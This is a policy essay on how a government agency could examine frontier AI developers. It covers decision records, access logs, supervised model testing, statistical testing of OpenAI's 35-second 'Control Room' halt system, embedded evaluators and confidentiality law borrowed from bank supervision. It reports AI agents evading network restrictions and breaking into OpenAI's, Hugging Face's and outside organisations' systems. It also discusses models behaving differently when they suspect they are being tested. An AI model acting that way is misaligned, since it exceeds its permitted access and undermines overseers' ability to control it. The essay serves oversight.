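*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the record of an important decision should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. It recommends that staff log the challenge before the decision, while it can still affect the outcome. Examiners could ask for records in this form and count the decisions that changed after a challenge. If a developer made 30 decisions about access to new models and changed none of them, the proposals may all have been sensible, or the decision-makers may have ignored objections.

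The only relevant line in the hypothetical developer's minutes is that a new model "cleared biological review after re-analysis". The papers don't explain the re-analysis, so the examiners ask for the results of every run of the test, including any that staff abandoned. For each run, they also ask for the version of the model, the tools it had and the time testers spent trying to draw out its abilities. The log shows that the model crossed the threshold in all four runs. A later analysis excluded 30 of the 90 questions as badly written, which brought the score below the threshold.

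Examiners should ask for records of all incidents, including those that staff classed as minor. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An examiner who asked in June only for records of serious incidents would probably have received nothing about it.

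Companies can also search old records again once they know what to look for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Examiners could require every developer to run a similar search as soon as one of them reports a new kind of incident.

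### Interviews and usage logs

The test log does not record why somebody discarded those 30 questions, so the examiners need to talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors should start with conversations. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. That overstates the case a little, since an interviewer who has read the log asks better questions, but it is a good reason not to let the reading go on for months.

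The examiners choose whom to interview from the staff directory, not from a list the company suggests. They separately interview the head of safety, the scientist who designed the test, the executive who ordered the re-analysis and two researchers who use the model. They ask each person when they first saw the score and what result would have changed their mind. The executive says that research staff got the model after the re-analysis, but one of the researchers remembers using it earlier.

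The examiners can settle that with access logs. They ask for one month of records on this model, showing who could use it and from what date, which safeguards were on, what other systems it could reach, and which alerts it set off. They compare the logs with records of chip use, which would reveal any use missing from the logs. They find that the executives gave 400 people access from 3 March, two days before the re-analysis of 5 March, which was the first written record of a reason to distrust the test.

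If the agency were concerned only with procedure, the examination could end here. But the logs cannot show whether the model is dangerous.

### Supervised use and the weights

The agency's own specialists test the model at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, with one of its engineers beside them. They rerun the disputed test with the 30 discarded questions, then with 30 new ones that the company has not seen. They try the model as research staff use it, and also a version without its trained refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

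The identity testers present to the model also matters. Krywko reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Examiners should therefore repeat some tasks under several identities, including one that suggests routine research.

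If the model scores just below the threshold on the new questions, the executives were probably right about the test, although they acted before they could have known.

Only two questions would justify going as far as the weights. One is whether the company supplied the same model that its staff use. Examiners can check this without copying anything by having the company's servers compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for both sets of weights. The other is whether something inside the model explains behaviour that tests cannot. Specialists would then have to run analysis software on the weights, in a room on the company's premises, with two people present and no connection to the outside. The methods for this are young, and most examinations should never get that far. (The security of whatever examiners do take away is a separate problem.)

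### Testing a 35-second stop

Examiners also need to test controls that nobody has complained about. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the work of models across its research infrastructure. Examiners could test the claim in OpenAI's *Control Room* that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

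According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software rejects every request until the service returns.

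Examiners should first define success. OpenAI measures time from the decision to intervene, while the Chinese report measures it from when Control Room receives the order. Ten minutes could pass between the two, so examiners should record both times and decide in advance which one the test will use. Here, a trial succeeds if the job produces no model output more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. A missing timestamp counts as a failure, because otherwise the company could improve its score by losing records. Programs that the model has already started on other machines may keep running after its output stops. Examiners should record these separately, since OpenAI's claim covers only model output.

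The examiners next choose a sample of frontier research jobs, because according to 凤凰网 the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and is still expanding to other research, while products for customers have their own arrangements for shutdown. They take the list of jobs from the software that assigns jobs to chips rather than from Control Room, because jobs missing from Control Room are the least likely to stop. They then pick jobs and times at random over several weeks, including nights and weekends, without warning the people who run them. The company loses some research time, though large jobs usually save their progress at intervals and can restart.

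The result depends on the same arithmetic as the bank examiner's sample of loans. If a share p of halts fails, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p with 95 per cent confidence, examiners need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so they need 59 trials. For p = 0.01 it gives 298.1, so they need 299.

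| Trials | Late halts | Failure rate the result supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | Below about 5% |
| 59 | 1 | Below about 8% |
| 93 | 1 | Below about 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Below about 1% |

Whether a 5 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often the company needs the control. With 20 real emergencies a year, the chance that at least one halt fails is about 64 per cent at that rate and about 18 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. For a control that might have to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital, 299 trials seem worthwhile. Examiners should fix the number of trials beforehand, because a team that can keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable will usually reach an acceptable result.

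All these figures assume that the trials are independent and representative. Halting 59 jobs with a single command is closer to one trial than to 59, since one stale permission could affect every job. Trials run in quiet periods also reveal little about whether a halt would work when the network is overloaded or an agent is interfering with the controls. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". The examiners should therefore switch Control Room off once, under supervision, and check that output stops as OpenAI says it will. They could also ask for the records of every genuine halt.

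Even a perfect score on stopping would cover only the last part of an emergency. In the incident at OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs and the audit that explained them, and a faster stop would not have shortened that delay. An examiner should also measure how long staff take to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do.

### Staff and cost

Examining six developers with teams of 15 to 20 each, about the size of the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks in 2014, would require 90 to 120 people. A team of 18 might have a head, five people who test models, four security and infrastructure engineers, three specialists in training and alignment, two in biology and chemistry, and three who read board papers and lead interviews. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit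 that role.

If the average salary is $300,000, and benefits, offices and secure equipment add another 50 per cent, each examiner would cost $450,000 a year and the whole staff between $40.5 million and $54 million. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than $300,000, while the ordinary US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000, so the agency would need its own scale, as the bank regulators have. At an average salary of $600,000, the total would double to between $81 million and $108 million. These figures exclude computing for the agency's own tests.

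Companies already plan to spend more than this on private evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages $200 million a year each, nearly twice the higher estimate for the public agency. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, but the agency and the companies would recruit from the same small group of people.

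### What governments and evaluators have been able to see

Government testers have had access to unreleased models since 2024, by agreement with the companies. That year the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards the testers checked on the Claude model. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

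Officials therefore used models before the public could, and at least one company fixed problems they found. But this was mostly supervised use, the fifth of the six kinds of access in the procedure above, without the papers, interviews and logs that should come first, none of which either body can demand. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes California's law as an attempt to let companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims, and expects the state to need more capacity for evaluation.

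AI developers have recently offered private evaluators wider access. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), they would have desks, access badges and a view of the company's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control and disclose what access they had not received. Anthropic could still redact sensitive material, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unflattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too.

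Six days later more than 100 people, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on how such arrangements should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree in public.
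3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited and temporary redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
4. Companies may not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that survives them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Some of the signatories run organisations that do this work, so they have an interest in the outcome. The conditions are still sensible, and they are useful for judging what happened next.

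OpenAI answered on 22 September with four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle gives the company time to fix the problems found before publication. This delay is normal for software flaws, which attackers could exploit once they are public, but harder to justify for a finding that executives ignored a warning.

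Anthropic was the first developer to begin providing such access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace. METR also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and, in October 2026, reported gaps in it.

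On 16 November OpenAI announced its own programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce reports its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

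| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms Anthropic calls employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Main limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI must confirm what staff said, or Apollo must establish it independently | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
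| Delivered by early December | One published assessment | Work under way | Work just starting |

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to see more people, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

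OpenAI meets some of the conditions. Transluce takes no payment, can publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the programme gives far less access than the conditions require, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, the subject outsiders know least about. Anthropic gave METR wider access but redacted most of its best evidence.

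The evaluators also depend on the companies to invite them back. The Forum has a detailed standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it does not address the pressure to secure future access, and that its check on employment misses pending job offers. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the financial and staffing ties between many of the Forum's members and the AI industry. None of this shows that any evaluator has softened a finding, but a reader cannot rule it out. An examiner with a statutory right of access, by contrast, does not need the company's invitation to return.

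### How examinations go wrong

A company can mislead examiners using only genuine documents, by choosing which ones to send. Warning signs include a file that contains finished reports but no drafts, several people describing a decision in the same words, and a sudden delivery of 100,000 pages. Examiners should therefore pick the items themselves, from lists that the company keeps for other purposes.

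Misbehaviour is harder to detect in a model that suspects it is being tested. Examiners may find that results change when they alter only the user's apparent identity, or that the model behaves better in tests than in logs of ordinary work. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognised the user. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models don't suspect they are being observed. Steinhardt replies that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an examination should use both logs and tests and state how far their results differed.

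Findings can be out of date on delivery. If a developer replaces its main internal model every six weeks and an examination takes ten, the report will describe a model that hardly anyone uses. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two figures side by side, how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. An agency could keep the same figures for itself. It can also send urgent findings immediately and concentrate on controls, which usually outlast any one model. For example, a finding that executives may grant access before recording their reasons will still apply to the next model.

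A shortage of expertise is easy to overlook because a weak team finds fewer problems, which makes the company look better. One sign of a shortage is that the company's engineers end up choosing the tests and explaining the results. Another is that the report omits some part of the business, such as the preparation of training data. An agency could have its rarest specialists help examine all six companies, which would also help it compare them, but it should list in each report what it was not competent to judge.

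The last danger, which grows as examiners get better at their work, is that managers may begin to treat an examination as proof that a model is safe and cut back their own checks. This has happened if a board paper cites the examiners' visit in place of the company's own analysis, or if a salesman mentions the visit to a customer. Anthropic has written that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility when private evaluators examine them, and a statute should make every developer accept the same responsibility when government examiners do. Examiners can help by never issuing a pass. They can report, for example, that 59 halts succeeded between two dates, and leave the company to argue that its system is safe.

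### From findings to orders

The examiners at the hypothetical developer can now record three findings. Executives gave 400 people access to a model that had failed a weapons test, two days before anyone had recorded a reason to doubt the test. Nobody told the board's committee that the head of safety had objected. The model scored just below the threshold when it was tested on new questions.

The agency should set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the company to fix the procedure. Under the corrected procedure, nobody would get access to a model that has crossed a threshold until a named executive has given written reasons and the committee has received them, along with any objection. Before closing the finding, examiners would check the dates for the next three decisions to grant such access against the access logs.

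The near miss calls for a faster response, a restriction on access to the model. A model may be able to do more than a single round of tests shows, and this model came close in one round. That same day, the agency could limit access to the 20 or so people who need the model for further testing, until a second team has repeated the work. If the company misses the 30-day deadline, the restriction could extend automatically to its other models in that risk tier, a kind of automatic escalation that Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not have ready.

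The agency should order a halt only when waiting could make the harm irreversible, such as when a model is copying itself to outside computers, or when test jobs with internet access keep running after an order to stop. Nothing here meets that standard, including a single late stop in 59 trials. The company should find the cause within a week and complete 93 new trials. Even with one failure, those trials would support a failure rate below about 5 per cent.

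An order to halt should specify which jobs must stop and by when, who will confirm that they have stopped, and what evidence would allow them to restart. It should also cover anything that depends on the model. If the company uses the model to watch other models for dangerous behaviour, switching it off removes a safeguard, and those other models may have to stop first.

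## Keeping what inspectors learn confidential

The examiners come away from the hypothetical developer with the head of safety's account of her objection, notes from four other interviews and the results of a weapons test. Much of this came from people who could have told them less. Bank supervisors get such material through a bargain in which banks and their staff speak openly and the supervisor keeps what they say from the public, competitors and anyone who might sue.

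The OCC (2026) proposes loosening the confidentiality of bank examinations but still defends the principle. It argues that without confidentiality, banks would hesitate to share information that might alarm the public, and examiners would find it harder to give useful criticism. It also warns that disclosure could drive away customers and cause runs. According to Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special*, secret examinations date from a time when panics were frequent and a rumour could start one.

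AI developers do not face bank runs, but the argument that confidentiality encourages candour still applies to them. With AI, another reason for secrecy is that some of the material could help a thief, a rival or a terrorist.

Much of the evidence that secrecy produces candour comes from officials and companies, who both benefit from secrecy. HSBC accepted an independent monitor in 2012 after prosecutors charged it with failing to control money laundering. The monitor said publishing his report would damage his relations with foreign regulators and with employees, whose candour he relied on. *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that another judge, John Gleeson, thought removing employees' names would deal with the concern about employees. That may work at an enormous bank, but a developer has one head of safety, and her colleagues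 would recognise her even without her name.

### The protections that banks have

Bank agencies protect what they call confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, ratings and supervisory letters. Under the OCC's current rules, a bank generally needs permission to disclose any of it, even a favorable report about itself. The New York Fed describes such information as the property of the Federal Reserve Board. The Richmond Fed has suggested that it sometimes makes sense to bar banks, as well as supervisors, from disclosing it. If sound banks could advertise good ratings, depositors would suspect every bank that didn't.

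In lawsuits, the agencies rely on the bank examination privilege, which courts created. The privilege protects only officials' opinions and recommendations, as Ginsburg (1992) explained in *In re Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency*. Shareholders had accused executives of the bank group Fleet/Norstar of concealing bad property loans, and they wanted the examiners' reports and interview notes. The appeals court ordered the agencies to hand over the factual parts of the notes.

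Even if an agency shows that a document contains opinions, the other side can obtain it by showing good cause, as Presnell on Privileges' *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (II)* (2022) explains. The judge weighs the document's relevance, whether the same evidence exists elsewhere, how serious the case is, the government's role in it, and whether disclosure would make officials more timid. The bank-examination privilege belongs to the regulator, so a bank can't use it without the regulator's support.

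Because judges created the bank examination privilege, federal courts apply it in cases about federal law but follow state privilege law in cases about state law, even if the examiners were federal. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended* describes a case in which a federal court in Kentucky found that the state did not recognise the privilege, and so gave FDIC and Federal Reserve records no protection. The parties settled before the court could reconsider.

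The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to exemptions. Exemption 8 covers material related to examination reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. Courts read it very broadly, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, and have applied it even to banks that no longer exist.

Since 2016, however, an agency using Exemption 8 has also had to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. In 2024 an appeals court told the Justice Department to show this for every part of the HSBC monitor's report, which is more than a thousand pages long. In January 2026 the district court read the report and let the department withhold all of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026) page lists an appeal as pending.

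Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a company in any industry. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

Criminal law adds less protection than banks might expect. Section 1906 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for a bank examiner to reveal borrowers' names or their loan collateral without authority. The broader Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority and carries the same maximum prison term.

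Agencies have also warned that anyone who discloses supervisory information may be stealing government property. The newsletter Open Banker calls this theory bad law and bad policy. The Justice Department now accepts that confidential government information must typically have economic value to the agency itself to count as property under the federal fraud statutes, and it applies a related test to theft. An examiner's criticism of a bank's controls is useful to the OCC, but the agency has no realistic way to sell it. The OCC (2026) has proposed removing the warning from its rules.

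### Showing lawyers' advice to an examiner

A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but it may lose that right by showing the advice to an outsider. Most federal courts apply this rule even when the outsider is the government, according to the law firm K&L Gates. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost that right for papers it had given to a Defense Department auditor. According to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*, the court said MIT had chosen to disclose them, even if it made that choice when it became a defence contractor.

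Banks do not face this problem because, under section 1828(x) of title 12, giving information to a banking agency during supervision does not waive any privilege against other people. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that this saves a bank from choosing between obeying its regulator and protecting its legal advice. The section does not make an unprivileged document privileged.

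It also does not settle whether examiners may demand privileged papers. *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they may not, but JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* argues that bank regulators can interview a bank's lawyers in full and examine their records. A statute for AI should answer the question directly. A sensible answer would let the company withhold legal advice but not facts, so that it could not hide a failed weapons test by copying a lawyer into an email about it.

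Section 1828(x) covers only the recipients it lists, so a new agency is not covered until Congress adds it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis, was not on the list at first. The Bureau argued that it had the same protection as the older agencies, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, but banks could not be sure a court would agree. Congress added the Bureau in 2012.

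### What protects an AI developer today

| Protection | Does it cover an AI developer? | What a new statute should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on confidential supervisory information | No | Define the protected information and say who may disclose it |
| Bank examination privilege | No | Create a privilege that also applies in cases about state law |
| Exemption 4 | Yes, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information it supplies | Promise confidentiality explicitly |
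| Exemption 8 | Not for an examination by a new AI agency | Add an exemption for AI examination reports |
| Criminal penalties | Partly, through the Trade Secrets Act | Cover outside experts and dangerous technical information |
| Non-waiver under section 1828(x) | Not for papers given to a new AI agency | Add the agency to the list |

Exemption 4 would protect a description of how the developer trains its models. It would be less likely to protect an examiner's finding that executives gave 400 people access to a model too early, because the agency would have written the finding itself. Another exemption protects officials' internal deliberations, but probably not a final letter to the company. A journalist who asked for the letter might therefore receive it with only the technical details removed. Some legislators would be content with that result, but they should choose it deliberately.

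Congress has filled gaps like this before. It clarified that the Securities and Exchange Commission counts as an agency under Exemption 8, as Judge Tatel noted in an opinion for a federal appeals court.

New York may be an exception to the table's last row. Its AI office belongs to the department that supervises the state's banks, and section 1828(x) covers information that "any person" gives a state bank supervisor in any supervisory or regulatory process. A developer could argue that the section therefore covers documents it gives the department under the RAISE Act. But Congress wrote the section with banks in mind, so a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on this argument until a court had accepted it.

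Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The article restricts the people who receive information and leaves the company free to publish its own.

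A US statute could copy most of Article 78. It is better than the American banking rules in two respects, since it does not generally silence the company and it requires deletion. It is weaker in making the penalty for a leak clear, because it sets none of its own and relies on other EU and national law. It also has no equivalent of the American non-waiver rule. A US agency would do best with Article 78's limits on collection, American rules on privilege, and a narrow ban on using examination results in advertising.

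### The breach at the Comptroller's office

Confidentiality rules do not prevent supervisory information from being stolen. In February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC about unusual activity by an administrative account in the agency's email system. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that April that an intruder had used the account to read staff emails and attachments. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* put the total at more than 150,000 emails from over 100 accounts. The intrusion began in May 2023 according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, or in June 2023 according to Finextra.

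The OCC (2025) said the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" for the breach. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the agency information electronically. Legal secrecy is meant to encourage banks to cooperate with the agency, and its poor security had damaged that cooperation.

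An AI agency would be an even more attractive target. A spy who broke into it, rather than into a single developer, might get all six developers' secrets, along with the examiners' notes on where each company's defences were weakest.

In July 2026 the three federal bank agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) responded with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026). Banks may now identify material they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or the detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a bank's systems. The agencies will then consider reading the material at the bank or directly on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. Examiners can still obtain the material for their records if they need it and their superiors agree. The statement gives banks no right they could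 enforce in court.

The agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material compromise within 72 hours. In the Federal Reserve (2026) announcement, that period starts when the compromise is discovered, but in the statement itself it starts once the agency reasonably believes a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed its intrusion on 12 February 2025 and on 14 April was still working out whose information the emails contained, so under the statement's wording the 72 hours might not have started for some banks by that date.

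For AI, the agency should notify every developer within 72 hours of having reason to suspect a compromise, even if it does not yet know whose information the intruder took. Some of these warnings will turn out to be unnecessary, but an unnecessary warning does much less harm than leaving a developer unaware for two months that somebody has a map of its network.

### Handling four kinds of AI material

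Examiners can safely copy most ordinary papers, including policies, minutes and the memo in which the head of safety recommended a delay. Other material needs stricter treatment. One starting point is *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks. SIFMA prefers that regulators read sensitive material, including information about a firm's AI models, on systems the firm controls.

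SIFMA represents the companies under examination, and some of its advice would leave examiners with too little information. It says firms should not share the results of penetration tests or "red-team" exercises, in which staff play the attacker, with anyone outside the company. At an AI developer, red-team results are some of the main evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Under the rules below, examiners see more than SIFMA would allow but keep little of it.

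| Material | What examiners should do | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run tests and analysis on the developer's machines, without copying the weights | A hash of the file, test results and a log of who had access |
| Training methods | View them in full on the developer's systems | A short description of whatever supports a finding |
| Vulnerability findings | Receive a summary of all of them and view full details of a sample | The summary; a full copy only to warn people at risk or after repair |
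| User data | Receive a summary and view a sample without identities | Totals and short excerpts that identify nobody |

Examiners should never take a copy of a model's weights off-site, because it would be as useful to a thief as the original. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The agency gains little from its own copy, since examiners can run the same tests at the developer's offices.

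A training method may be valuable because of one idea that takes a sentence to explain. Redaction would either leave that idea visible or remove what examiners need to understand why a model misbehaves. Examiners should therefore read the whole method but write down only what the finding requires. For example, they could record that training rewarded a model for finishing tasks even when it broke a security rule, without recording how the developer calculated the reward. Examiners will remember what they read, so limits on working for a rival afterwards would protect training methods better than encryption would. If a method leaked, the government could have to compensate the developer for taking its property.

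Vulnerability findings include flaws that a model has discovered in other companies' software and weaknesses in the developer's own safeguards. A list of unrepaired flaws would show attackers what to exploit. Examiners usually need only the number of flaws, their severity, whether the developer has told the software's makers, and how long repairs are taking. If a developer claims to have reported all 2,000 flaws that its model found, examiners can pick 59 at random and check the notices on the developer's screens. If all 59 are in order, examiners can be about 95 per cent confident that the developer failed to report fewer than 5 per cent of the flaws.

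The exception is a flaw that puts other people in immediate danger while the developer delays. The agency should then be able to take the details and send them to whoever can repair the software.

Examiners need user data less often than any other material. An exception in American financial privacy law (*12 U.S.C. § 3413*) lets supervisory agencies examine bank customers' records, but people tell AI systems about illnesses, marriages and political views that no loan file would contain. Users often type their own names or describe themselves in ways that identify them, so deleting account names is not enough. The developer should screen any sample of conversations before examiners see it, and examiners should test the screening with a few invented conversations that contain names. Examiners should see identifiable records only for a particular incident and with a senior official's approval,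 and they should not copy them.

When examiners view files on a company's systems, the company can see which ones interest them. Examiners can partly hide this by opening more files than they need. The company could also change a file after they leave, so examiners can order it to preserve each important file and record the file's hash to make any later change detectable. If the company disputes a finding, examiners must also be able to submit the file to a judge under seal.

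### The case against secrecy

In a June 2026 letter to senior officials at four financial agencies, the Republican senator Bill Hagerty (2026) accepted that confidentiality encourages candour but argued that officials had abused it. His main example was a set of FDIC letters about cryptocurrency, which told banks to "pause" or refrain from providing digital-asset services. Because the agency treated the letters as confidential supervisory information, the banks could not publish them, and many dropped the business. Hagerty argued that the FDIC had thereby suppressed a lawful activity without authority from Congress.

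In his second example, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City cited confidentiality in 2022 when she refused to tell Senator Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, why an institution had lost its account with the Reserve Bank. Toomey's staff said she had previously acknowledged that the information was not confidential.

The FDIC may have had good reasons to be cautious about cryptocurrency, but secrecy prevented outsiders from judging them. The public first saw the letters, in redacted form, in December 2024, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released a larger set of documents in February 2025, under new leadership. Margaret Tahyar (2019), a banking lawyer, had already told the Senate that secrecy can shield supervisors from accountability. An AI agency could similarly tell every developer in private to stop serving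 a lawful industry, or to delay a model for political reasons.

Hagerty asked the agencies to let banks share supervisory information confidentially with the Treasury secretary and members of Congress whenever the banks choose. He also asked them to consider allowing disclosure to lawyers, auditors, suppliers and possible merger partners. These changes would help a company that thinks its supervisor is too harsh, but they wouldn't expose a supervisor who is too lenient, because a company that benefits from leniency has no reason to complain. Silicon Valley Bank's customers might have wanted to know about its 31 open findings, but its managers would have been very unlikely to disclose them voluntarily.

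The FDIC and the OCC had their own proposals by August 2026. The OCC's would let a bank share supervisory information without approval with six kinds of recipient, including affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) predicts problems with the condition that service providers accept OCC examination and enforcement. The FDIC's proposal would allow a similar set of recipients and use a "good cause" test for other disclosures, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Comments on both proposals closed on 5 October.

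Both proposals say that a document a bank writes for its own business does not become confidential supervisory information in the bank's hands merely because examiners have a copy. An AI statute should adopt this rule whatever happens to the rest of the proposals. Under it, the hypothetical developer could not refuse to give its memo to a court on the ground that examiners had seen it, and the agency could not stop the developer from publishing it.

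Sharing inspection findings with merger partners would be riskier in AI than in banking. A developer that learns why a rival's training run failed could save months of work, even if the merger never happens, while a bank gains only a little from learning about a rival's weak loan controls. The agency should approve such disclosures individually and exclude technical details.

### Telling the public later or in less detail

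The bank proposals would generally allow disclosure after 25 years. That is too long for AI, where a model may be obsolete within two. The agency could publish a summary of each serious finding a year after the developer corrects it, since facts such as executives having ignored a procedure soon lose their commercial value. The summary would leave out anything still dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon.

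Serious accidents justify earlier publication. When a bank failure causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, an inspector general must review the failure, and the agency must release the report on request without using Exemption 8 to remove information about the bank. Congress could require a similar report when an AI developer's failure causes deaths or major damage, so both the developer and its supervisor would know that confidentiality ends after a serious accident.

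Aggregate reports can appear sooner, but they conceal companies' identities less well when there are only six. If the agency reported that one developer had let staff use a model after it failed a weapons test, people would try to work out which one, and the other five would already know it wasn't them. The agency can safely report how many findings it issued in a year, how long companies took to correct them and how often it missed its own deadlines. It should combine rare events into broader categories.

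The HSBC case offers a middle course between total secrecy and publishing a full report. The monitor's report stayed secret, but the Justice Department filed public summaries with the court every quarter. One revealed that senior managers had improperly resisted criticism from internal auditors, which made a final audit report more favourable to the business. The summary disclosed this serious finding about a named bank without naming the managers or helping money launderers.

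### Sharing with legislators and other governments

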